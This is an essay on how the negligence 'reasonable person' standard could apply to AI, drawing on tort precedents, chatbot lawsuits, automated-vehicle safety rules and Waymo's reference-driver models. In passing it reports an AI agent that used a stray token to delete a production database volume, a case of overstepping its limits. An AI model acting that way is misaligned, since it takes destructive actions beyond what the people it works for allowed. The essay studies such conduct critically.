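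That sentence goes further than the case required. Disregard of radios was not universal, since one company supplied them and some masters elsewhere brought their own. Their use of radios showed that the precaution was practical, which would have been much harder to prove if nobody had tried it.

Custom can also help the injured person. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was hurt when an ordinary glass shower door broke, at a time when many landlords were fitting shatterproof glass. New York's highest court treated the custom as powerful evidence against the landlord, though the jury still had to decide whether following it was reasonable.

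Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, explain that custom deserves weight because it can reflect what a trade has learned over many years. A handful of companies set the customs of AI developers, which are new and reflect little of this learning. Courts defer more to the customs of doctors, but Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI engineers will get the same treatment, because AI engineering isn't a licensed profession that disciplines its members.

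A suit against OpenAI resembles the tug case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, allege that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, they don't need to show that other developers did better, because OpenAI's own practice suggests that the precaution was available. The company could reply that refusing to reproduce a song is simpler than deciding when to end a conversation with someone in distress, and that ending it might also do harm.

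### A buggy without lights

Sometimes legislators have already decided what care requires. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a couple were driving a buggy at night without the lights required by New York law. A car hit them and killed the husband. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of carelessness, and they found the husband blameless. Benjamin Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself unless it was excused. Jurors had "no dispensing power" to relax a duty the legislature had imposed. The widow lost because, at that time, a victim's own negligence defeated the whole claim.

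This doctrine, negligence per se, applies only if the statute aims to protect the kind of person who was hurt from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner who had injured her, and the same court held that the missing license did not prove that the treatment was careless. A court following that decision would presumably say the same about a chatbot that gave sound legal advice in breach of a licensing law.

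Breaking a safety rule can even be the careful choice. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a statute required pedestrians on a highway to walk facing traffic, but two people walked with their backs to it because far more cars were using the other side of the road. The court excused them. Obeying a statute also does not prove that someone was careful, because a statute sets only a minimum level of care (Hurwitz and Lu) and a reasonable person often does more.

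### Stop, look and get out

Oliver Wendell Holmes also wanted judges to write such rules. He argued in 1881 that a judge who has watched many juries decide similar cases should eventually be able to decide them himself. He got the chance to write one on the US Supreme Court in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman had slowed his truck to five or six miles an hour at a level crossing where a small building hid the track. A train going at least sixty killed him. His widow won before a jury, and the railroad appealed.

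Holmes reversed the verdict. He wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle". He acknowledged that juries usually decide what due care requires, but thought that when a standard is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all".

Holmes's rule lasted seven years. John Pokora stopped his truck at a railway crossing where a line of boxcars on the first track blocked his view. He looked and listened, heard nothing, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him on the next track. The lower courts applied the rule and found against him without letting a jury decide. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Cardozo, sent the case back for a jury to consider.

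Cardozo pointed out that drivers hardly ever get out to look, and that doing so is "very likely to be futile, and sometimes even dangerous". Suppose it takes Pokora fifteen seconds to walk back, climb in and drive onto the main track. A train at 30 miles an hour covers 660 feet in that time, so getting out helps only if he can see at least that far along the track. At the speed of Goodman's train, he would have to see a quarter of a mile.

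Holmes's rule was less rigid than its reputation, since it applied only to drivers who could not be sure by other means whether a train was dangerously near. Its advantages were that drivers and railroads knew what the law required, and that plaintiffs with the same facts would have got the same result. But Holmes had considered only one crossing when he wrote the rule, and it required the same precaution at every obscured crossing.

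The same judge held that driving without lights was negligent in itself but refused to hold that staying in one's truck was, partly because a legislature had written the first rule. The precautions also differ. Lights make a buggy easier to see on any road and almost never make it less safe, whereas getting out of a truck can leave the driver worse off. A standard can therefore become a rule when the situation recurs in much the same form and the precaution is easy to take and nearly always helps.

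The same test applies to rules for AI agents. A rule against using a password that the user never offered resembles the law on lights, because obeying it rarely hurts anyone. A rule that an agent must stop and ask before every deletion is closer to Holmes's rule. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database and has to delete the old copies as it goes. If it stops halfway at three in the morning to wait for an answer, both copies may stay active, and the shop may charge its customers twice. A careful engineer would have asked before starting. An evaluator that enforced the rule at every deletion would penalize the agent for finishing the job safely.

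### Experts and technical standards

Jurors can picture a level crossing without help, but they need experts to explain how competent engineers build software. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the expert's opinion.

Evidence presented in court can change the practice it describes. When lawyers first brought X-rays to court in the 1890s, many doctors objected that jurors would trust the images too much. Courts admitted them anyway, as long as experts explained them. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases to protect themselves, and Hurwitz and Lu suggest that this helped make X-rays a normal part of medicine.

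Experts often rely on technical standards, written specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Hurwitz and Lu studied 107 reported American cases that discuss industry standards and found that following a standard is almost never enough to win the case for a defendant, and departing from one is rarely enough to lose it. Much of the argument is about whether jurors should hear about the standard at all, since they may mistake an official-looking document for the law.

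In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 trial over a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla rely on an engineering standard that classifies its driver-assistance system as one that a human must supervise. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Pennsylvania's supreme court, by contrast, held in 2023 that manufacturers may not defend against design-defect claims by showing that they complied with industry standards, because this draws attention away from the product and toward the manufacturer's conduct. An evaluator of AI outputs has the same reason to ignore a developer's certificates, which don't show whether a particular answer was acceptable.

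Hurwitz and Lu found the cases in their survey by keyword search and do not claim that the sample is complete. They had ChatGPT draft the survey and the discussion of AI from their outlines and case summaries, then revised the text, so individual citations are worth checking. The main finding is more reliable because it agrees with what courts have said about custom since *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Why AI standards may not be safe harbors

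Many AI companies would like a safe harbor, a set of steps that protects them from liability if they follow it. Two candidates are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will treat such documents as evidence of reasonable care and not as safe harbors, unless legislators tell them otherwise.

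Railroads and carmakers developed their standards over decades, as people learned from accidents, but AI standards have arrived before most AI accidents have happened. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a company following recognized standards meets some of the act's requirements, but this presumption doesn't automatically decide a negligence claim.

Another problem is that a company could follow both standards without ever asking what its chatbot says to a child who talks about self-harm. The standards describe how an organization should look for risks, test its systems and keep records. However, Hurwitz and Lu concede that judges may be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, since jurors would otherwise face a question with no obvious limits.

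AI systems also change quickly, so a standard from 2027 might show that a safeguard was technically possible in 2026, but not that a careful developer would have known to use it then. If a developer adds the safeguard after an accident, American courts generally won't let jurors treat the repair as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. But they may let jurors hear about the repair if the developer claims the safeguard was impossible.

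Courts also treat a company's internal safety policies as relevant but not decisive, so a plaintiff could point to a document such as Anthropic's constitution and argue that the company fell short of it. If courts made such policies binding, lawyers would advise companies to promise less in them.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which produced the new restatement on medical malpractice, is also working on AI. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project will produce principles for courts and legislators rather than a restatement, because there were too few decisions to restate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names two law professors, Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan, as the project's reporters, who lead the drafting.

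The project covers bodily injury and property damage. It excludes defamation, privacy and copyright. It probably also excludes the lost bookings of PocketOS's customers, unless lost data counts as damaged property. According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". His interview with the law firm covered testing, monitoring and guardrails, and how to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that use their models, and end users.

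The institute had preliminary drafts by May 2026, but only members and participants can log in to read them. The many people involved include judges, lawyers for injured people, scholars such as Choi, Zipursky and Diamantis, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The developers' employees know how these systems work, but their employers have a large stake in how the principles define reasonable care. Outsiders can't yet judge how much influence these employees have had.

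### Negligence suits against chatbot makers

Courts already have many cases that could give the standard content. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who died after forming an attachment to an AI companion. A federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed in May 2025, but Hurwitz and Lu note January 2026 reports that the parties had settled on undisclosed terms.

Suits against OpenAI have multiplied since then. A California court put twelve of them under joint management in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the total could soon pass fifty, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Eight states sued in October, mainly alleging false claims of safety, according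 to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), so their suits are closer to advertising law than to negligence. The families' cases were still going on in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

Much of the argument so far has been about elements of negligence other than breach. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say the company was careless not to report a user who later carried out a school shooting, after it had flagged her account for violent planning (Michigan Public, 2026). Before a jury can consider whether a reasonable company would have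 reported her, a judge has to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product.

In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argues that the teenager had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. The second point also bears on breach, but repeated advice to seek help would not excuse a harmful answer given alongside it.

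Rulings that let a suit continue add little to the standard. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim at the start assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could justify a verdict. An April 2026 order in *Lyons v. OpenAI* decided even less. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge rejected a related suit in state court as a reason to halt the federal one. Neither this order nor the one in *Garcia* decided what a careful developer would have done.

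### When most cases settle

Most civil suits settle, and settlements create no precedent. This matters less in an old field such as driving, where courts already have a century of decisions. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements to slow the growth of case law on chatbots, even as companies change their products to avoid further suits.

Settlement can also make the remaining decisions unrepresentative. Suppose a developer faces a hundred claims, and juries would find it negligent in sixty. It settles ninety-five, goes to trial on the five it seems most likely to win, and wins four. Juries will have found reasonable care in 80 percent of the cases tried, but would have found it in only 40 percent of all the claims. An evaluator trained on published decisions would inherit this bias.

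Government suits may not produce public rulings either. State attorneys general can insist on a ruling where a grieving family might reasonably prefer money and privacy, but they also settle. In August 2026 they settled with Meta over claims similar to those they now make against OpenAI.

Developers' lawyers have to guess what a jury would say. If several companies add the same safeguard because of these guesses, it becomes industry custom, and experts can present it in court as evidence of reasonable care. The safeguard may be a good one, as X-rays were, or it may be a warning that mainly protects the company. Nobody outside the companies will have decided whether it is enough.

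## Turning a verbal standard into tests: the careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses how careful a self-driving car has to be before lawsuits settle the question. Under the Act, the transport secretary must authorize a car before it can drive itself on public roads with nobody monitoring it, and must consider whether it can do so safely and legally. The secretary must also publish a statement of safety principles to guide these decisions. The principles aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

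The careful and competent driver is a standard closely related to the reasonable person, and it is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). A court applies it to a person's driving on one past occasion. Officials who authorize an automated car have to judge driving that hasn't happened yet, so they need to say in advance what a careful and competent driver does, in enough detail for engineers to test the car against that description.

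### Three possible drivers

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles. They consulted on three standards: that a vehicle be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents all agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they couldn't agree on a standard, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the government. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation paper, the Department for Transport recounts this history and makes the choice.

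The same car can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of a self-driving car, which has time to brake but doesn't. The car might still meet the second standard, because the crash isn't its fault, but it fails the first, because a careful driver brakes for people who break the rules. The third standard depends only on the total, so a car could meet it while being worse than most people at noticing cyclists, if it did well enough on highways.

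The department proposes the first standard. It reasons that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Several respondents wanted a higher standard. The department rejected this mainly because nobody had defined a measurable one, and because requirements stricter than the international rules would delay the cars and any improvement in road safety they bring.

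The lack of a definition is a poor reason, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The worry about delay is more serious, but it depends on how much safer the cars are than the drivers they replace, which the standard is supposed to establish.

### Behaviors instead of crash rates

Some people wanted the standard to be a number, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department's main objection is that nobody could collect enough evidence before authorizing a car. If careful drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its rate was lower. This is because a fleet only as good as those drivers would have a chance of *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent, of getting that far without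 one. A pilot with a hundred cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 120 years to cover that distance. A pooled accident rate like the one Diamantis proposes would have the same problem.

Crash rates also differ between kinds of road, and some British police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Comparisons with ordinary crash statistics can still be useful before self-driving cars are as widespread as human drivers, although techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argued that they would be "largely ineffective" until then. The department itself cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, that reports 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Figures like these can't determine whether to authorize a new company's first car, but they can show whether a fleet meets the standard once it is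 on the road. The Act requires the secretary to report on this every year.

The draft principles therefore describe how a careful and competent driver behaves. The department sorted the answers it received into five themes: controlling the vehicle; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. It turned these into principles and added some that apply only to machines, such as staying within the car's design limits, bringing the total to ten.

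Under the tenth principle, a company that compares its car with human drivers should use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This sensibly combines the normative and descriptive readings of "reasonable". Officials decide which drivers should be the model, and the data then show how those drivers behave. The benchmark will still include any bad habit these drivers share, such as driving at the speed limit past a row of parked cars that could hide a child.

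But the principles are very general. A car should take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm, but an engineer can't tell from that phrase how many tenths of a second count as timely. The draft also doesn't rank the principles, so it's unclear what a car should do when two conflict.

### What the public made of the phrase

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on the standard, which the department paid for. The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

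Participants tended to describe a careful and competent driver by what she does, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm, and rarely by crash statistics. Some found the phrase vague ("quite woolly", as one put it). They also disagreed about how many real drivers it fits. One person thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others in the same group wanted the standard to mean the top 5 percent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers qualified.

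Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people thought the standard was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 61 of 84 did. This is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks, because the organizers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one, and people accepted the benchmark only once this was clear. They were approving of a driver who is better than average, and the words "careful and competent" don't specify how much better.

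When participants considered particular accidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This resembles Kneer's finding that people judge a decision less reasonable once they know it ended badly. A regulator who reasoned this way after every crash would in effect demand a car that never crashes.

Rural participants disagreed about how strictly a car should follow the rules. Drivers wanted it to cross road markings when it needed to, and some feared that rigid rule-following would provoke drivers behind it. Non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, exactly. Under the draft principles, cars should both follow the Code and behave in ways other road users understand, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

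In a survey after the workshops, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most. Another 16 chose crash and injury figures from real use, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. People openly distrusted information from the carmakers.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, called the draft a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have published its response, so the ten principles are still a draft.

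### Borrowing a driver from the examiners

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a test for automated lane-keeping systems that uses a more concrete definition. The careful and competent driver would be someone who drives well enough to enter the training program for driving examiners at CBR, the body that runs Dutch driving tests.

This replaces a description with a group of real people whom a regulator can identify and watch driving. A British workshop participant who had been a driving instructor for 22 years suggested something similar. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a list of competencies for self-driving vehicles in commercial pilots.

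A driving exam is a weak test for a machine because it samples only a little driving and relies on what examiners know about people. Someone who parks neatly and checks her mirrors will almost certainly recognize a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. A machine could pass the same exam and fail to recognize the child, so it needs tests of abilities that examiners can take for granted in a person.

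International rules now use the same hypothetical driver. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully self-driving systems, number 185, which requires them to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafters relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough.

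Sources give different dates for when the regulation takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* puts the expected date about a month after adoption, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027. The later date is more likely, because countries have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation.

The experts haven't even settled whom the driver must be careful about. In May, an expert from a group called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of road users, and some of the others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

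Under these rules, a manufacturer has to work out what a competent and careful driver would do and then argue that its car does at least as well. To make that argument for a two-second emergency, the manufacturer needs a numerical model of that driver.

### A driver who never looks away

A reference model is a computer program that simulates how a defined hypothetical person would drive. Engineers put it and the self-driving system into the same simulated emergency and compare the results. The simplest models, such as those in an earlier UN regulation on lane-keeping systems, give the driver a fixed response time. But people respond sooner when a danger develops quickly, so a fixed time is too lenient in some emergencies and too strict in others.

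Waymo's NIEON model avoids this problem. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is always looking at the danger. No such person exists, but Waymo's engineers estimated how quickly she would respond in each type of situation from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. They also based how hard she brakes and swerves on what people do in crashes and near-crashes.

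Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's system in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports and other records, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software in a simulator, wherever the vehicle and the road were suitable.

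In 52 of these simulations, the software replaced the driver whose mistake had led to the crash, and it never repeated that mistake. In the other 39, the mistake was someone else's. The software avoided 20 of those crashes without any emergency action, for instance by slowing down early. In 3 cases another vehicle hit it from behind and it could do nothing. The remaining 16 became emergencies, and the researchers reran those with NIEON driving instead.

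| In the 16 emergencies | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 10 | 12 |
| Collisions that still happened | 6 | 4 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 84% | 93% |

All six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent involved someone turning left across another vehicle's path. Waymo's system did better in each, mainly because it responded sooner.

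A half-second difference in response time can determine whether a car hits an obstacle. At NIEON's maximum braking of 8.3 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles an hour) needs 20² / (2 × 8.3), or about 24 meters, to stop. If the obstacle is 40 meters ahead, a driver who brakes after half a second stops with 6 meters to spare. One who brakes after a full second has only 20 meters left and hits the obstacle at about 8 meters per second.

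### A driver who changes her mind

NIEON responds once, with a set maneuver. In 2026 Waymo introduced a more flexible model, the Reference Driver (ReD), which keeps revising its plan as the emergency unfolds. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, Nature Communications) describes how it works. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to avoid being surprised.

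Schumann and colleagues give timings for one simulation in a 2025 preprint of the paper. The driver is traveling at 15 meters per second, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes hard.

She first has to notice, which takes 0.6 seconds in this case. The model receives only how large the other car appears and how fast that size is growing, not its distance or speed, and it can't detect growth below a certain threshold.

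The model then updates its predictions of what the other car will do by generating many possible paths for it. It gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road, because a driver who expected everyone to swerve at her could hardly drive. If the other car starts to break the rules, the model stops giving those paths more weight.

Next the model checks the current plan against these predictions. The plan looks bad if it is likely to end in a collision, and somewhat bad if it involves losing speed, leaving the lane or braking harshly. At each step, the model adds to a running total of surprise:

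*E*(new) = *E*(old) + *λc*,

where *c* is how bad the plan now looks and *λ* controls how quickly surprise builds up. Until *E* reaches a threshold, the driver merely extends the plan she has. When it does, she makes a new one. A sudden danger makes *c* large, so she responds to it faster. In the example, the total takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold.

To choose a maneuver, the model compares a limited number of combinations of braking and steering, since people can't consider every option in an emergency. It picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that combines the preferences above with a bonus for actions that reveal more about the situation. Here it picks emergency braking. The driver needs 0.2 seconds to move her foot to the brake, so her car begins to slow 1.4 seconds after the car in front did. If the new plan starts to look bad, surprise builds again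 and she makes another.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it matched how people behave when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car drifts into their lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a situation in which another car turns right at a red light into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of Canadian volunteers in a driving simulator. Like the volunteers, it usually avoided a collision when the other car had been waiting at the line and often crashed when the other car never stopped. This is good evidence that the model captures part of how people respond, at least when there is only one other vehicle.

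### Whether the benchmark is fair

Waymo built the benchmark it uses to judge its own cars. The NIEON study had four authors, all of whom worked at Waymo, and the ReD paper had seven, four of whom worked there. The hypothetical driver's skill depends on choices that look technical. ReD crashed in 82.3 percent of simulations in which a drifting car headed straight for it. After Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6 percent. A company could therefore make the benchmark easier to beat by having its hypothetical driver consider fewer plans.

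In Waymo's defense, data from human drivers limit how far anyone can bend the model, because a modeled driver that was much too clumsy would no longer match the data. Waymo has also released research code and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to reach a consensus on such models. The license forbids commercial use, which limits what rival companies can do with the code, but academics can check it for choices that favor Waymo. It would help more if a regulator fixed the model's settings before any company tested its cars against it.

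It's also unclear whether ReD represents a careful driver or just a typical one. Schumann and colleagues set out to reproduce how people behave, including when they crash, while Waymo presents the model as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark". The model doesn't simulate distraction, so it probably drives better than some of the volunteers did, since about a tenth of them crashed at the junction without visibly reacting. But matching the volunteers' behavior in a simulator doesn't show that the volunteers drove as well as they should have.

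But a driver who crashes less isn't always more careful. When the researchers removed the model's uncertainty about what other cars would do, it swerved early and avoided every drifting car. They point out that this was the better choice only in hindsight, since an early swerve could have caused a collision if the other car had returned to its own lane.

A standard based on human limits is harder to justify when the defendant is a machine. A self-driving system that could have stopped in time but didn't still matches NIEON if NIEON would have crashed too. Negligence law would be stricter, because it requires people to use any extra skill they have. So matching an attentive human is better as a minimum than as a full test of whether the machine did what it should. Scanlon and colleagues say they were not trying to set a safety target.

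NIEON also starts each emergency at the tested system's speed and position, so if the system drives too close to the car ahead, NIEON starts too close as well. Both may then crash, and the comparison won't show that a careful driver would have left more room. In one of the sixteen emergencies, the risk of serious injury was slightly higher with NIEON than in the original crash. The original driver was going just under the speed limit, while NIEON started at the Waymo car's speed, which was exactly at the limit.

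The researchers chose this design to separate last-second reactions from earlier caution, and they reported the 20 crashes that earlier caution prevented. They also suggested building another model for that earlier stage. Waymo says ReD can already represent how a competent driver avoids dangerous situations, although the main published tests concern emergencies.

Sixteen emergencies are too few to show much about collisions. Waymo's system and NIEON had different results in only two of them, both in Waymo's favor. If the two were equally good, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The injury figures are more convincing, because Waymo's system had the lower risk in all six cases where at least one of them crashed, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But these were all left-turn crashes in one Arizona city. The software is also old. Scanlon and colleagues published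 the study in April 2026 but had run the simulations by 2022. ReD should make larger tests easier, because it doesn't need people to label each scenario by hand.

Finally, good driving doesn't guarantee safer roads. The Department for Transport assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, road safety will improve. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 crashes per million miles, or 400 in total. Self-driving taxis with 2 crashes per million miles take over 10 million of those miles, which cuts the total to 380. But the taxis also attract train passengers, which adds 15 million miles of driving and 30 crashes. The city now has 410 crashes a year, even though the taxis drive better than the people they replaced.

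The Act allows for this by making safer roads a separate aim, and the annual report is supposed to check whether that aim is being met. Cities may also care about effects that a test of how well a car drives doesn't measure. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), for example, also covers congestion, accessibility and the jobs of taxi drivers.

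### What general assistants lack

Regulators and engineers could get this far because driving is unusually easy to specify. Everyone agrees that collisions are bad, and they are easy to recognize. An emergency lasts a few seconds, and the driver can do little except brake, steer or accelerate. Millions of people already drive under written rules, and researchers have recordings of how they do it. A simulator can rerun a crash with a different driver because the physics of cars is well understood.

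Hardly any of this is true of a chatbot that advises a tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. Any harm comes weeks or months later and depends on what the landlord, the tenant and perhaps a judge decide. No simulator can reliably rerun those months with a careful lawyer in the chatbot's place, and the lawyer could have given many different sensible answers. It isn't even clear what outcome would be the equivalent of a collision. A tenant who loses her home but wins compensation may or may not think the advice was good.

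Some of the work that AI agents do is closer to driving, because a failure such as the loss of a database is easy to detect and nobody wants it. A developer could rebuild PocketOS's systems in a safe copy, replay the agent's record up to the moment it found the stray token, and then hand control to a series of careful engineers, much as the researchers handed control to NIEON. If nearly all of them stopped to ask Crane, the developer would know what a careful engineer does in that situation.

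The developer should also hand over at earlier points, or the engineers will inherit the agent's mistakes, such as its belief that deleting a volume would fix a login problem. Someone other than the developer should choose the engineers, using a published qualification like the Dutch one. The engineers would know they were in a test and would probably take more care than usual, which helps because the aim is to find out what careful people do. The main obstacle is cost, since few developers will pay engineers to replay thousands of records if a language model can simulate a careful engineer for a few cents.

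## Whether language models can stand in for the reasonable person

People can judge only a tiny share of what AI systems do. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a panel of twelve people spends five minutes on each. Each action would take an hour of the panelists' combined time, so the company would need 125,000 panelists working eight-hour days. Even courts and agencies, which decide far fewer questions, find it expensive to ask people what they think. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel reports that a full mock trial can cost $60,000 and that a 2004 estimate put a federal agency's survey at $65,000. A language model can judge an action in seconds, so developers will be tempted to use one instead.

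### Predicting an opinion and deciding a case

A language model might correctly predict that most engineers would forgive a certain shortcut, but the shortcut could still be unreasonable on the normative reading of the standard.

Arbel accepts this. He thinks simulated people are most useful where the law depends on what real people understand, as it does with misleading advertisements, and least useful where a court has to weigh costs against benefits or protect a minority. He puts negligence in between.

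Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a 1999 case about a television advertisement that showed a fighter jet among the prizes for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed Leonard's claim to the jet because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement for an offer. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and she had no practical way to find out how teenagers saw it. Arbel would let a judge in her position ask teenagers simulated by a language model. The judge could still rule against their view, but she would have to defend her ruling as a choice instead of presenting it as a fact about what people think.

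At least one US judge has tried something similar, asking chatbots in 2024 about a disputed insurance contract. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, by Waldon, Schneider, Tobia and colleagues, notes the case and warns against accepting at face value what chatbots say legal texts mean. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls using chatbots this way "Potemkin interpretation", a fluent facade with nothing behind it. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, one speaker said that arbitrary choices in a model's design disqualify it as an ordinary reader. Another thought it an advantage that models are prediction engines. They agreed that judges should not hand over their decisions to models, at least for now.

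The Potemkin objection is strong against a model that decides cases. It is weaker against a model that only predicts opinions, because such a model can be accurate without understanding the opinions it predicts, and its accuracy is what matters for that purpose.

### Three studies with simulated people

Arbel repeated three published studies with language models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He had to guard against memorization and sycophancy. A model may have memorized legal doctrine, so it could recite the Hand formula without having learned how ordinary people judge. Models also tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want, so a model that sees a cheap precaution and an expensive one side by side may infer that it should treat them differently.

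His solution was to treat each session as a separate experimental subject, since a model reached through a programming interface has no memory of earlier sessions. In the first two studies, he assigned versions of a case to sessions at random and compared the average ratings, so no answer could be influenced by another. He focused on the differences in ratings between versions because the effect of a memorized rule that raised every rating equally would cancel out. He ran each study once with plain prompts and once with personas, in which the model played an invented person such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leaned Democrat.

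The first study was Jaeger's test of whether custom or cost matters more to people judging negligence. Seven models rated the same cases. The table gives the change in ratings on Jaeger's 21-point scale.

| | When the precaution was common | When it was worth its cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

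Legal textbooks teach that custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so a model that merely repeated them should have given more weight to cost than to custom. When given personas, six of the seven models gave more weight to custom, as people do, which is good evidence that they had learned something about lay judgment. But they exaggerated the effect of custom about twofold and the effect of cost about fourfold. Without personas, which is how most people use a model, cost affected the models' judgments nearly as much as custom did. Arbel suggests that people may care about cost more than Jaeger's study of 99 participants could show, and Jaeger's later experiments give this some support.

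The second study, by the law professor Roseanna Sommers, was about consent. A customer buys something he plans to give away, because he wants reward points for a trip. The clerk lies about what the product is in one version and about the points in the other. People thought that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but also that it left more of his consent intact. Legal doctrine implies the opposite, so the models could hardly have got this pattern from memorized law. Seven of the eight models also judged that the lie about the points left more consent intact.

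Their actual ratings differed greatly, though. When the clerk lied about the points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 out of 7 on average, and models with personas rated it at 2.42. People leaned toward finding consent, while the models leaned firmly against it. A developer who checked only whether ratings moved in the right direction would miss this disagreement. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there was deception.

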